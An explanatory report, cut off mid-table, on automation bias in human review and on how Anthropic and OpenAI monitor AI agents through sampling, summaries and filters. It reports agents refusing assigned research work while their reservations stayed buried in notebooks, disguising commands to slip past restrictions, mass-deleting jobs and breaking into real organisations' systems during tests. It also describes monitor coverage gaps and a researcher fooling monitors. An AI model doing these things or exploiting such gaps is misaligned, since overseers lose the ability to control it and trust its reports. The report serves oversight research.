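# Human review of automated risk scores and AI-written session summaries

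## Why people defer to scores and summaries

In human review of automated assessments, a machine scores or summarises a case and a person then approves the result, changes it or acts on it. Courts, police forces, welfare offices and insurers adopted this practice first. Companies that run AI systems now use it to check what their users have done, and what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) have done for those users. The person is meant to catch the machine's mistakes, and psychologists have studied since the early 1990s how often people do.

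### One queue, in numbers

An imaginary company has an AI assistant that handles a million sessions a week. A session is one continuous stretch of conversation or work, either between a user and the AI system or by an agent alone. Its transcript is the full record of messages, actions and results. The company wants to find the harmful sessions, such as one where a user planned a fraud or an agent deleted files that nobody had asked it to touch.

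A monitor is a model or classifier that reads sessions before a human does and marks the ones that look harmful or unintended. It gives each session a risk score, a number that estimates the chance of a bad outcome. (Courts and banks use the same term for the number or level that a formula assigns to a defendant or a borrower.) The company picks a threshold, and every session that scores above it gets a flag, which sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees the score and a session summary, a short account that another model wrote, which she reads in place of the transcript. An override is a decision against the machine's recommendation. It can correct the machine or replace a right answer with a wrong one, and researchers can count both in the records of American courts, which this report discusses later.

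Suppose 100 of the million sessions are harmful, the monitor flags 90% of them, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,090 flags, 90 are correct, or about 8%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure from the rates alone: (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.083. The monitor wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless sessions, but there are 9,999 harmless sessions for every harmful one, so most flags are false. If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful instead of 100, about 90% of the flags would be correct with the same error rates.

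The queue is attractive because it saves time. At two minutes a flag, 1,090 flags take 36 hours, about one person's working week. Reading a million transcripts at ten minutes each would take roughly 167,000 hours, or more than 4,000 people working full time that week. In two minutes a reviewer can read a summary but not most of the transcript, so the saving depends on the reviewer not opening the transcript.

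Reviewers also learn that most flags are wrong. A person who closed every flag without looking would be right eleven times out of twelve, but would let through all 90 harmful sessions the monitor had found. Lowering the threshold makes this worse. If the monitor then caught 99 of the 100 harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, reviewers would face about 10,100 flags and 337 hours of work, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

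Nobody reviews the 10 missed sessions. If the company's staff read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, which would take 167 hours, they would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of the ten. So the company learns of false flags every day but almost never learns of a missed case unless somebody outside complains.

### What the errors are called

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on the machine's advice when the advice is wrong. For example, a reviewer suspends an account because the summary describes a user who wants to hide payments,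 although the transcript shows a novelist working on a plot. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a support worker reads an alarming complaint about an account but drops the matter because the monitor had flagged nothing.

Complacency means watching a machine less carefully than the job requires because it usually works. It is closely related to automation bias, and some researchers treat the two as one. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

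Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People reject a machine's output that they should have followed, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias as harming decisions through too much compliance, and aversion as harming them through too little. Which tendency is stronger seems to depend on the task and on how much of the work the machine does. A reviewer in the queue above could show both in one afternoon. After twenty false flags, she may dismiss the twenty-first without reading it, yet accept without checking a fluent summary that describes a session as harmless.

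*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without looking at easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they look at the evidence, see that it conflicts, and follow the machine anyway. Both require contrary evidence that the person could have consulted, so a reviewer who has the score but no access to the transcript may pass on a wrong answer without showing automation bias.

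They also set aside errors that come from an unreasonable workload. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli military system that produced lists of possible targets in Gaza. According to the evidence they cite, analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a name. They class that as wrongful use of the system, since the analysts had no real chance to check. The usual term for this is nominal review, in which a person signs off without the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. Training might help a biased reviewer, but it doesn't help one who has only two minutes and can't open the transcript.

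### The cockpit experiments

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

But a checklist can mislead in either form, so the finding didn't show whether the automation itself made people less watchful. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on work with Mosier and others, describes an experiment that isolated the effect of automation. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, and half had only the instruments. The experimenters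 told the aided group that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right.

The flights contained 100 events. In six of them, the aid gave no prompt although the instruments showed that action was needed. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). In six other events, the aid prompted an action that the instruments contradicted, and students with the aid followed the prompt an average of 3.92 times (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong prompts, and one followed none.

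Yet the aided students did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. Anyone judging the aid by its average would keep it, and might be right to. But on the few events the aid got wrong, people missed problems they could have seen without it. Human reviewers are included in a review queue to catch those errors.

The students made errors by following the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 82% when it was 94%. Overestimating the machine therefore does not explain the result well. Students who agreed in a questionnaire afterwards that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

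These were students with a joystick and nothing at stake, but professional pilots did no better on a starker test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported on trials in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides an alert message. When the alerting system falsely announced a fire during the flight, virtually all of them shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A reviewer's own account of how carefully she checks is therefore weak evidence of how carefully she checks in practice.

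Skitka then tested some obvious remedies with another 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's directives, some that they must, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half saw the word "Verify" next to every directive. Pairs did no better than people flying alone, and neither the order to verify nor the on-screen reminder made a difference. Only the lesson about errors helped. Students who had it followed 2.59 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but it did not reduce omission errors. Testing pairs comes close to testing a second signature on a file, a common safeguard, though each pair's co-pilot was also doing multiplication problems.

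### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines why the job goes badly even for willing people, in process plants and on flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones.

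People then lose practice. Physical skills fade without use, and so does the knowledge people need to diagnose a fault. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual but has less. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. A reviewer who joins a company after it adopts AI-written summaries is in a similar position, because she may never have read enough ordinary transcripts to recognize an odd one.

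Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 that found even highly motivated people unable to keep useful visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the company installed the machine because it decides faster than a person, on more factors at once, and then asked a person to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow them as they happen and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that he "has been given an impossible task".

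Her argument drew on scattered studies and included no experiment of its own. A session transcript doesn't change, so a reviewer can reopen it tomorrow, whereas a chemical plant operator has to deal with a runaway reaction immediately. The reviewer is therefore limited by how many hours they have, not by how fast they can react. The rest of the argument still applies. Judging whether a summary is "acceptable" means judging whether it is plausible and well written, and a wrong summary can be both.

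Bainbridge wrote that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even when others would be more efficient. She expected the most reliable systems to need the most operator training, because their operators get the least experience. She also advised against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A company that planted false summaries in its review queue would run the same risk.

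### What newer studies found

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) covers 35 experiments from the decade to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. About a third came from health care, where the effects are large. In one, 27 radiologists graded mammograms while seeing a category suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In another, 30 physicians read heart traces, and the accuracy of the heart specialists among them fell from 85% to 42% when the automated diagnosis was wrong.

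Expertise helps but falls well short of solving the problem. In the review, expertise and the effort people put into checking were the most consistent protections against over-reliance. Knowledge of AI is a less certain protection. In an experiment with 9,000 people, those with little background in AI tended to reject its advice, those with a moderate amount relied on it too much, and only the best informed struck a balance.

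Explanations helped less than their designers hoped. Radiologists who saw a heatmap of the regions behind an AI system's verdict did better when the verdict was right but over-diagnosed when it was wrong, probably because they focused on the highlighted regions. Similarly, in a study of personnel selection, people who saw one overall matching score for a candidate checked less than people who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse.

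Studies disagree about whether accountability reduces automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which having to answer to others reduced it. Romeo and Conti found no support for accountability as a remedy. In the personnel study, stressing people's responsibility did not make them check more, but warning them that the system could be wrong did. This matters for any institution that relies on a named person's signature, and for European law, which includes requirements for human oversight of AI and is discussed again in the credit score case.

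These numbers cannot show how common automation bias or over-reliance is at work, because Romeo and Conti selected experiments about those problems. Some of the experiments also supplied far more wrong advice than a working system would. In the study of heart traces, for example, half of the single diagnoses were incorrect. The experiments measure how far a wrong answer on the screen can sway a person's judgement.

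Three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in the same review had different results. The experiments, with samples of 605, 904 and 1,345 people, asked participants to make decisions about teachers' jobs using files that contained a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, they were more willing to act on a low prediction when the teacher's name suggested a Moroccan background than when it suggested a Dutch one, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

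The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, and found that the aid changed what they noticed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with human advice. Both results can hold if people lean on any confident advice already on the page, and machines can supply such advice for every case with little effort. *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, does find a preference for machines. In its six experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Romeo and Conti object that the dissenting studies overlook people who voice doubts about AI advice and then follow it, as radiologists did in one experiment. That answers only part of the challenge, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured which advice people followed.

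The selective result may be the more troubling one for a review queue. A reviewer who overrides the machine only when its answer contradicts her expectations will correct some people's scores but not others'.

A further problem with checking a language model's output is that the model may be more capable than the reviewer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people hard questions along with an older OpenAI model's answers, and told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first of two studies, with 192 participants, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy where the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In the second, participants could search the internet to test the model's answers, and they became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

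Companies are likely to need this kind of checking more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. It also reports that models now more often tell a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release, leaving more for reviewers of real sessions to find.

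### Deciding before seeing the answer

If people defer because they see the machine's answer first and build on it, one remedy is to hold it back. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people recruited online. Each participant saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong.

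The study compared six conditions. One group had no AI. Two groups saw the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these also saw how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The other three designs forced some thought. One group made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the last had to click to see it. The researchers called these three designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis serves the same purpose.

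People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing designs than with the designs that only gave explanations, but they still followed the AI into mistakes they would have avoided on their own. The comparison pools the three forcing designs, so the improvement can't be attributed to deciding first alone. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, which they found harder to use and trusted less. Most of the gains went to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A company that chose its review screen by asking reviewers which one they preferred would probably end up with one that prevents fewer mistakes.

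Later experiments on having people decide before seeing the AI's view had mixed results. In a study of mock judgements about a defendant's guilt, people who saw the AI's view first were significantly more likely to side with it when it was wrong. Among 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, however, seeing the AI's reading first improved overall accuracy, though wrong readings also swayed the doctors more. Doctors who judged first tended to stick to their own reading if the AI disagreed, and to trust the AI too much afterwards if it agreed.

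For the company with 1,090 flags, the bigger drawback of deciding first is time. Reviewers must read the transcript before the summary, so each flag takes ten minutes instead of two, and the weekly load rises from 36 hours to 182. The company could ask for this on one flag in ten, or 109 transcripts taking about 18 hours, and count how often the reviewer's first view and the summary disagree. Only about nine of those 109 sessions would be harmful, so it would take months to learn how often a summary hides real harm.

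## How OpenAI and Anthropic review AI sessions they cannot read in full

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run review queues like the one described above. Anthropic has one system that checks what customers do with Claude and another for alignment review, which means checking whether an AI system's conduct in a session matched what its users and developer intended. OpenAI has described a system for alignment review of the coding agents its own staff use. In all three, models read the sessions first and a person sees only a small part of the record.

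### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that can operate a computer by clicking and typing. The company expected spam and fraud, and it also worried about harms nobody had thought to list. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues in February 2025, describes what Anthropic's safety staff built in response. In the paper's example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. A reviewer who sees only that session can't tell whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

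Suppose someone uses Claude to run a click farm. A model first writes an interaction summary, which covers one prompt and Claude's response to it. With screenshots, an interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the small units of text or image that a model processes. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used. For a long interaction, the summary omits well over 99% of the record, including the screenshots and nearly all of the user's own wording.

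A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. This is the first step that examines sessions together, so it can reveal a pattern such as five hundred sessions that each include one click on an advertisement. But the model has only the summaries, so it cannot recover anything they left out.

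The same step sorts users into tiers of harm, following definitions and examples in the model's instructions. No person reviews users in the lower tiers. For the rest, a reviewer reads the usage summary. If she agrees that it points to a violation, she opens the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's prompts, and the company may then warn or ban the user. The random sample is a sensible precaution, since a model chose the citations. If she doesn't agree, though, the procedure doesn't call for her to open any prompts.

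Companies more often use a classifier, which gives each interaction a single score. The company can count how many of a user's scores exceed a threshold, but if a click farm runs five hundred sessions, each one scores low and the count doesn't flag the user. The summaries describe what happened in each session, so a model can detect that all five hundred include clicks on the same advertiser's banner.

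Classifiers also learn a fixed list of harms. To find others, staff would have to read unflagged traffic, which Sumers and colleagues consider impractical at this scale and a possible threat to privacy. Their summarizing model also has a list, but it is instructed to flag plainly harmful use outside it. It flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the list did not cover. Anthropic runs the summaries alongside its classifiers. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour found through the summaries was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

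Members of the safety team checked the interaction summaries against the originals, rating each on a four-point scale. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. A usage summary built from 500 interaction summaries would include about 20 inaccurate ones. A click farm would still be obvious, but a single bad summary can hide a harm that happens in only one session.

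The evidence for the usage summaries is weaker. The team called them highly reliable without giving an accuracy figure. It scored the harm tiers against the judgement of reviewers who had started by reading the summary. The experiments on seeing a machine's answer first suggest that those judgements would lean towards the summary. Having some reviewers read the prompts first would have been a cleaner test.

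Clio, another Anthropic system, also summarizes interactions, but it then groups similar ones into clusters across many users. This gives a broad view of how people use Claude, while hierarchical summarization examines one user closely and raises flags. Clustering might expose a click farm that spread its work over fifty accounts, even though no single account would look odd. A lone user's one dangerous request would be hidden in a cluster but could still stand out in a summary of that user's activity.

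### Anthropic's monitor for its own agents

Anthropic's staff also use Claude agents for their own work, including the development of later models. An agent left alone to repair a data pipeline might misread the request and delete something. Anthropic wants to detect such mistakes, as well as any deliberate harm. It described its monitoring in an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview and updated the description in its August 2026 Risk Report. The monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted, so it can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one.

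Two monitors read the traffic, though neither covers all of it. The completion-only monitor reads what the agent wrote, including its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it acts or answers), but not the engineer's request or the results from the agent's tools. The prompt-and-completion monitor reads all of these. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger at ai.rud.is, gives the share of traffic each monitor covers.

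| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Completion-only | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion-only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions in common coding-agent software | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
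| All other traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads whatever the completion-only monitor flags.

Suppose the engineer's agent takes ten consequential actions, and each has an independent 25% chance of selection. The chance that the monitor reads at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Prompts in such software normally include the session's history so far, so the monitor will see a bad third action if it selects any action from the third to the tenth, a chance of 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. A bad tenth action appears in no later prompt, so the chance of seeing it is only 25%, though the completion-only monitor may still catch it if the agent's reasoning reveals the action. At a share of 0.2%, the monitor has about a 2% chance of reading any part of a ten-action session.

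The monitors look for problems including severe violations of what the user wanted, deception, sabotage, weakened security and attempts to escape observation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) would add a category for anything the monitor cannot explain, arguing that an odd session is worth reviewing even when nobody can say what is wrong with it.

Anthropic tests the monitors on transcripts that contain known misconduct to measure how often they miss it. In the April tests, the completion-only monitor flagged 96% of a set of deliberately stealthy sessions, but only 72% of single pieces of reasoning that another model had written to imitate a misaligned agent. In some of the missed cases, the imitated agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it. The monitor also flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic, nearly all of which was presumably harmless.

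Long sessions can also be harder to monitor. On one hard benchmark, the prompt-and-completion monitor caught 87% of cases, but only 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. On Anthropic's own test set, it caught 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of padding, so the size of the effect in practice is hard to judge.

### What the filter removes

Flagging 1% of a very large volume of traffic produces far more flags than a research team can read, so Anthropic filters the flags in a second stage before people see them. This stage removes common kinds of false alarm, then uses hierarchical summarization to pick out the most worrying cases. In April it discarded 95% of the flags, and about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. By both accounts, the staff who make the final check read about 50 sessions a week by hand.

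Anthropic tested this filter by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the filter passed on four of them. With five cases, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The company also said that it regularly changes the filter without measuring how the changes affect the share of real cases it keeps. The filter stopped at least two flags it should have passed on, from sessions in which agents mass-deleted computing jobs.

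By August, thezvi had reported that the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also threw out most of the true ones. The imaginary company's monitor produced 90 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. If a filter cuts the false flags 185-fold and keeps 40% of the correct ones, reviewers see about 41 cases, of which 36 are real. The number of harmful sessions that nobody looks at rises from 10 to 64, but reviewers would surely say the system had improved, because the share of correct flags among the cases they see rises from 8% to almost 90%.

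As thezvi argues, whether the losses are tolerable depends on whether they are random. Suppose an agent misbehaves in the same way in five sessions, the monitors flag all five, and the filter has an independent 40% chance of passing each one. The chance that at least one reaches a person is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and one is enough to start an investigation. But if the filter always drops that kind of case, no reviewer sees any of the five. A test that measures only the share of cases kept can't distinguish these situations.

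Anthropic acknowledges that its coverage has gaps, some of which an AI system could in principle predict, and it omits the details from the public versions of its reports. It has since narrowed these gaps by extending offline monitoring to most other uses of frontier agents by its staff, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitoring system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the remainder came mainly from unusual or local setups. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking checks the agent's actions and reasoning after each session for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules. It passes suspicious cases to people, and OpenAI said that the more severe ones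 go to a person within 30 minutes.

If the same engineer ran the same overnight task at OpenAI, the monitor would almost certainly read the whole session, so nothing would be lost to sampling. Information would be lost when the monitor reduced the session to a severity level. Over five months the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions and, by Tarre's account, raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, and none at the highest level. At ten minutes a transcript, the rate assumed for the imaginary company, one person could read all seven in full in little more than an hour. OpenAI's reviewers can therefore skip the summaries, at least for these alerts, but what they can find depends almost entirely on how the monitor rated the other sessions.

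The absence of top-severity alerts is much less reassuring if the monitor is poor. OpenAI did find agents that disguised commands to get past restrictions or tried to upload files to the public internet. It interpreted this behavior as overeagerness to finish the user's task and reported no sign of sabotage or scheming.

OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as other cases, and offered this as evidence that it works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that this gives outsiders little evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

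To illustrate the objection, suppose 100 sessions contain misconduct, 20 of them blatant and 80 subtle. The monitor catches all 20 blatant cases and 10 of the subtle ones, while employees report 15, all blatant. The monitor has caught every case that employees reported, and twice as many cases as they did, but it has missed 70 of the 100.

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. They estimate the population by multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number of marked animals in the second. Here that gives 30 × 15 / 15 = 30, but the true number is 100. The formula works only if the two catches are independent, and employees and monitors are not independent when both are more likely to catch blatant cases.

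Test cases planted by staff avoid this problem because the company knows how many there are. Both companies use them, but a planted case is informative only if it resembles what a misbehaving agent would do. Another check is to read transcripts selected without regard to their scores. When Anthropic's researchers assessed Mythos Preview, they spent tens of hours reading training and test transcripts and did not observe many important misses. They had selected a substantial minority of those transcripts at random or by other means that ignored the models' scores.

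That reading is also relevant to the worry that a monitor might cover for an agent from the same model family. Anthropic ran a few small tests in which a model could overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and found nothing concerning. It cautioned that the scenarios were probably unrealistic and that a model did most of the grading.

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well either company's monitoring works. It says Anthropic reported how often monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. The August figures on the filter provide some of the missing information.

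GovAI also wants companies to publish the share of planted attacks that reviewers escalate after receiving them. This would be the most direct measure of human review, because the other measures only track whether a case reaches a reviewer. The cockpit experiments suggest that reviewers may still misjudge the cases that reach them.

### When the flags were not recorded

All of these figures assume that the monitors are running, but one of Anthropic's safeguards was off for eleven months on some platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block responses that could help someone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with models to provide training feedback. Roughly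 50,000 people had access, vetted by the vendors who employed them and not by Anthropic, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so that traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Even a careful reviewer could not have detected the failure, because her queue would have been just as empty if there had been no harmful conversations.

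A count of flags by platform might have revealed the problem. When Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. A working log would probably have recorded a similar number of flags, so eleven months of zeros on that much traffic should prompt someone to check whether the monitoring is connected.

Of the 1,197 conversations, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations dealt with knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations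 were short.

This is only partly reassuring, because although people read 92 transcripts, a model had decided which ones needed explaining. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had judged harmless. Anthropic found that one model-run search for cybersecurity incidents had missed a whole set of relevant transcripts.

Anthropic concluded that other gaps of the same kind probably exist without its knowledge. Its February 2026 risk report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and the company retroactively raised that report's rating from "very low" to "low".

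### Relying on what the agent writes

Much of this monitoring depends on the agent's own words. Anthropic's completion-only monitor reads almost nothing else, and OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions. If an agent's reasoning left out what it was doing, both monitors would work less well than they did in tests.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside a company could begin operating outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR ran experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be, and collected the companies' own observations of misleading reasoning. It also tested how well models perform on four benchmarks when they write no reasoning, because a model that needs to write out its steps to do something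 difficult will leave a trace when it plans something harmful. A model that can do the same work without writing out its steps may not leave one.

A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitors by acting as a misbehaving AI. METR (2026) reported that the researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the researcher had brainstormed and kept notes in private, and METR judged that monitors with access to those notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately. It concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors because their planning is mostly visible. This protection lasts only as long as agents plan in text that monitors can read and that reflects what they go on to do.

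If a model's reward in training depends on its reasoning text, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns rewards, regardless of what it then does. AI companies therefore try to hide the reasoning from whatever calculates the reward. Anthropic found that it had repeatedly failed to do so, and more than once it believed it had fixed the problem before finding new sources of it. According to figures that thezvi quotes from the August report, the reasoning was exposed in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring, but has no evidence that it made the reasoning less truthful.

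People who use agents also rely on what the agents write. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers put real effort into the start of a task, setting limits on what the agent could do, breaking the work into small pieces and drafting a plan with the agent. Most never followed the agent's reasoning as it worked.

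Afterwards, several of the developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and assumed that if the plan was good, the code was too. "I don't care what it does in between," said one, who read the plan and objected if he disliked something in it. These developers relied on a document written before the work instead of checking the work itself. An agent can depart from a plan halfway through, and another developer in the same study complained that agents would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

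They also took other shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, although several pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests. Some skimmed the agent's closing summary of its changes and compared it with the agent's reasoning, so they were only checking one of its accounts against another. They tended to trust the agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language, because they couldn't judge its work. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two models can easily make the same mistake.

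One developer instead read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him in other teams' meetings to know exactly what the code did. Others checked more strictly when changing an old, complicated system than when building a prototype. Developers often had difficulty because they had not written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size in a program the agent had produced. Bainbridge's operators had the same trouble with plants they no longer ran by hand.

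Seventeen interviews can't show how common these habits are, or how many errors they let through. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers gave their agents small tasks, which makes skimming less dangerous. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody could read everything an agent does.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents, and add that users who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They also point out that agents' reports sometimes conceal failures. Their argument relies on existing research, including the Microsoft interviews, which share an author with the paper, so it is not separate evidence about how developers behave.

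The interviews matter for the companies' own safety arguments. In April Anthropic counted its staff as an important additional layer of monitoring, because they know the mistakes its models make and usually review the work without taking the model's claims at face value. That may well be true of researchers whose job is to study such failures, but one experiment in the August report shows how this skepticism can lapse.

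Anthropic researchers asked Claude agents to search for new kinds of training data that make a model misaligned, so that the company could study them. The agents worked on improving known methods but would not invent new ones. According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the researchers were following scores and summaries that looked healthy, and found the agents' reservations three days later, when somebody read the agents' notebook. thezvi thinks the agents had fair reason to hesitate, and calls the episode a failure of process and perhaps also of trust. He thinks a model that is going to refuse needs to be free to say so openly.

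## Anthropic's 2026 incidents and the model's own account

In July 2026 Anthropic searched old transcripts of its own security tests and found that Claude models had broken into the computer systems of three real organisations. The earliest break-ins dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it initially managed to reach had noticed them. Over the next three months the company found more cases and revised its explanation of them, because the first had relied on what the models had written about themselves.

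### The tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide secret information on a machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure a model's capabilities, so it runs them without the safeguards it adds to released models. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online.

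According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started the review and stopped all its security tests on July 23, then identified three incidents the next day. The evidence was already in its files, but Anthropic had watched only some high-risk tests as they ran, and for most tests it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

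The table includes a fourth incident, which the July review missed.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's system and read one person's details | Part of the exercise | The run used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied and altered user records at a company whose name resembled the fictional target's | A real company taking part in the exercise | The model lost access |
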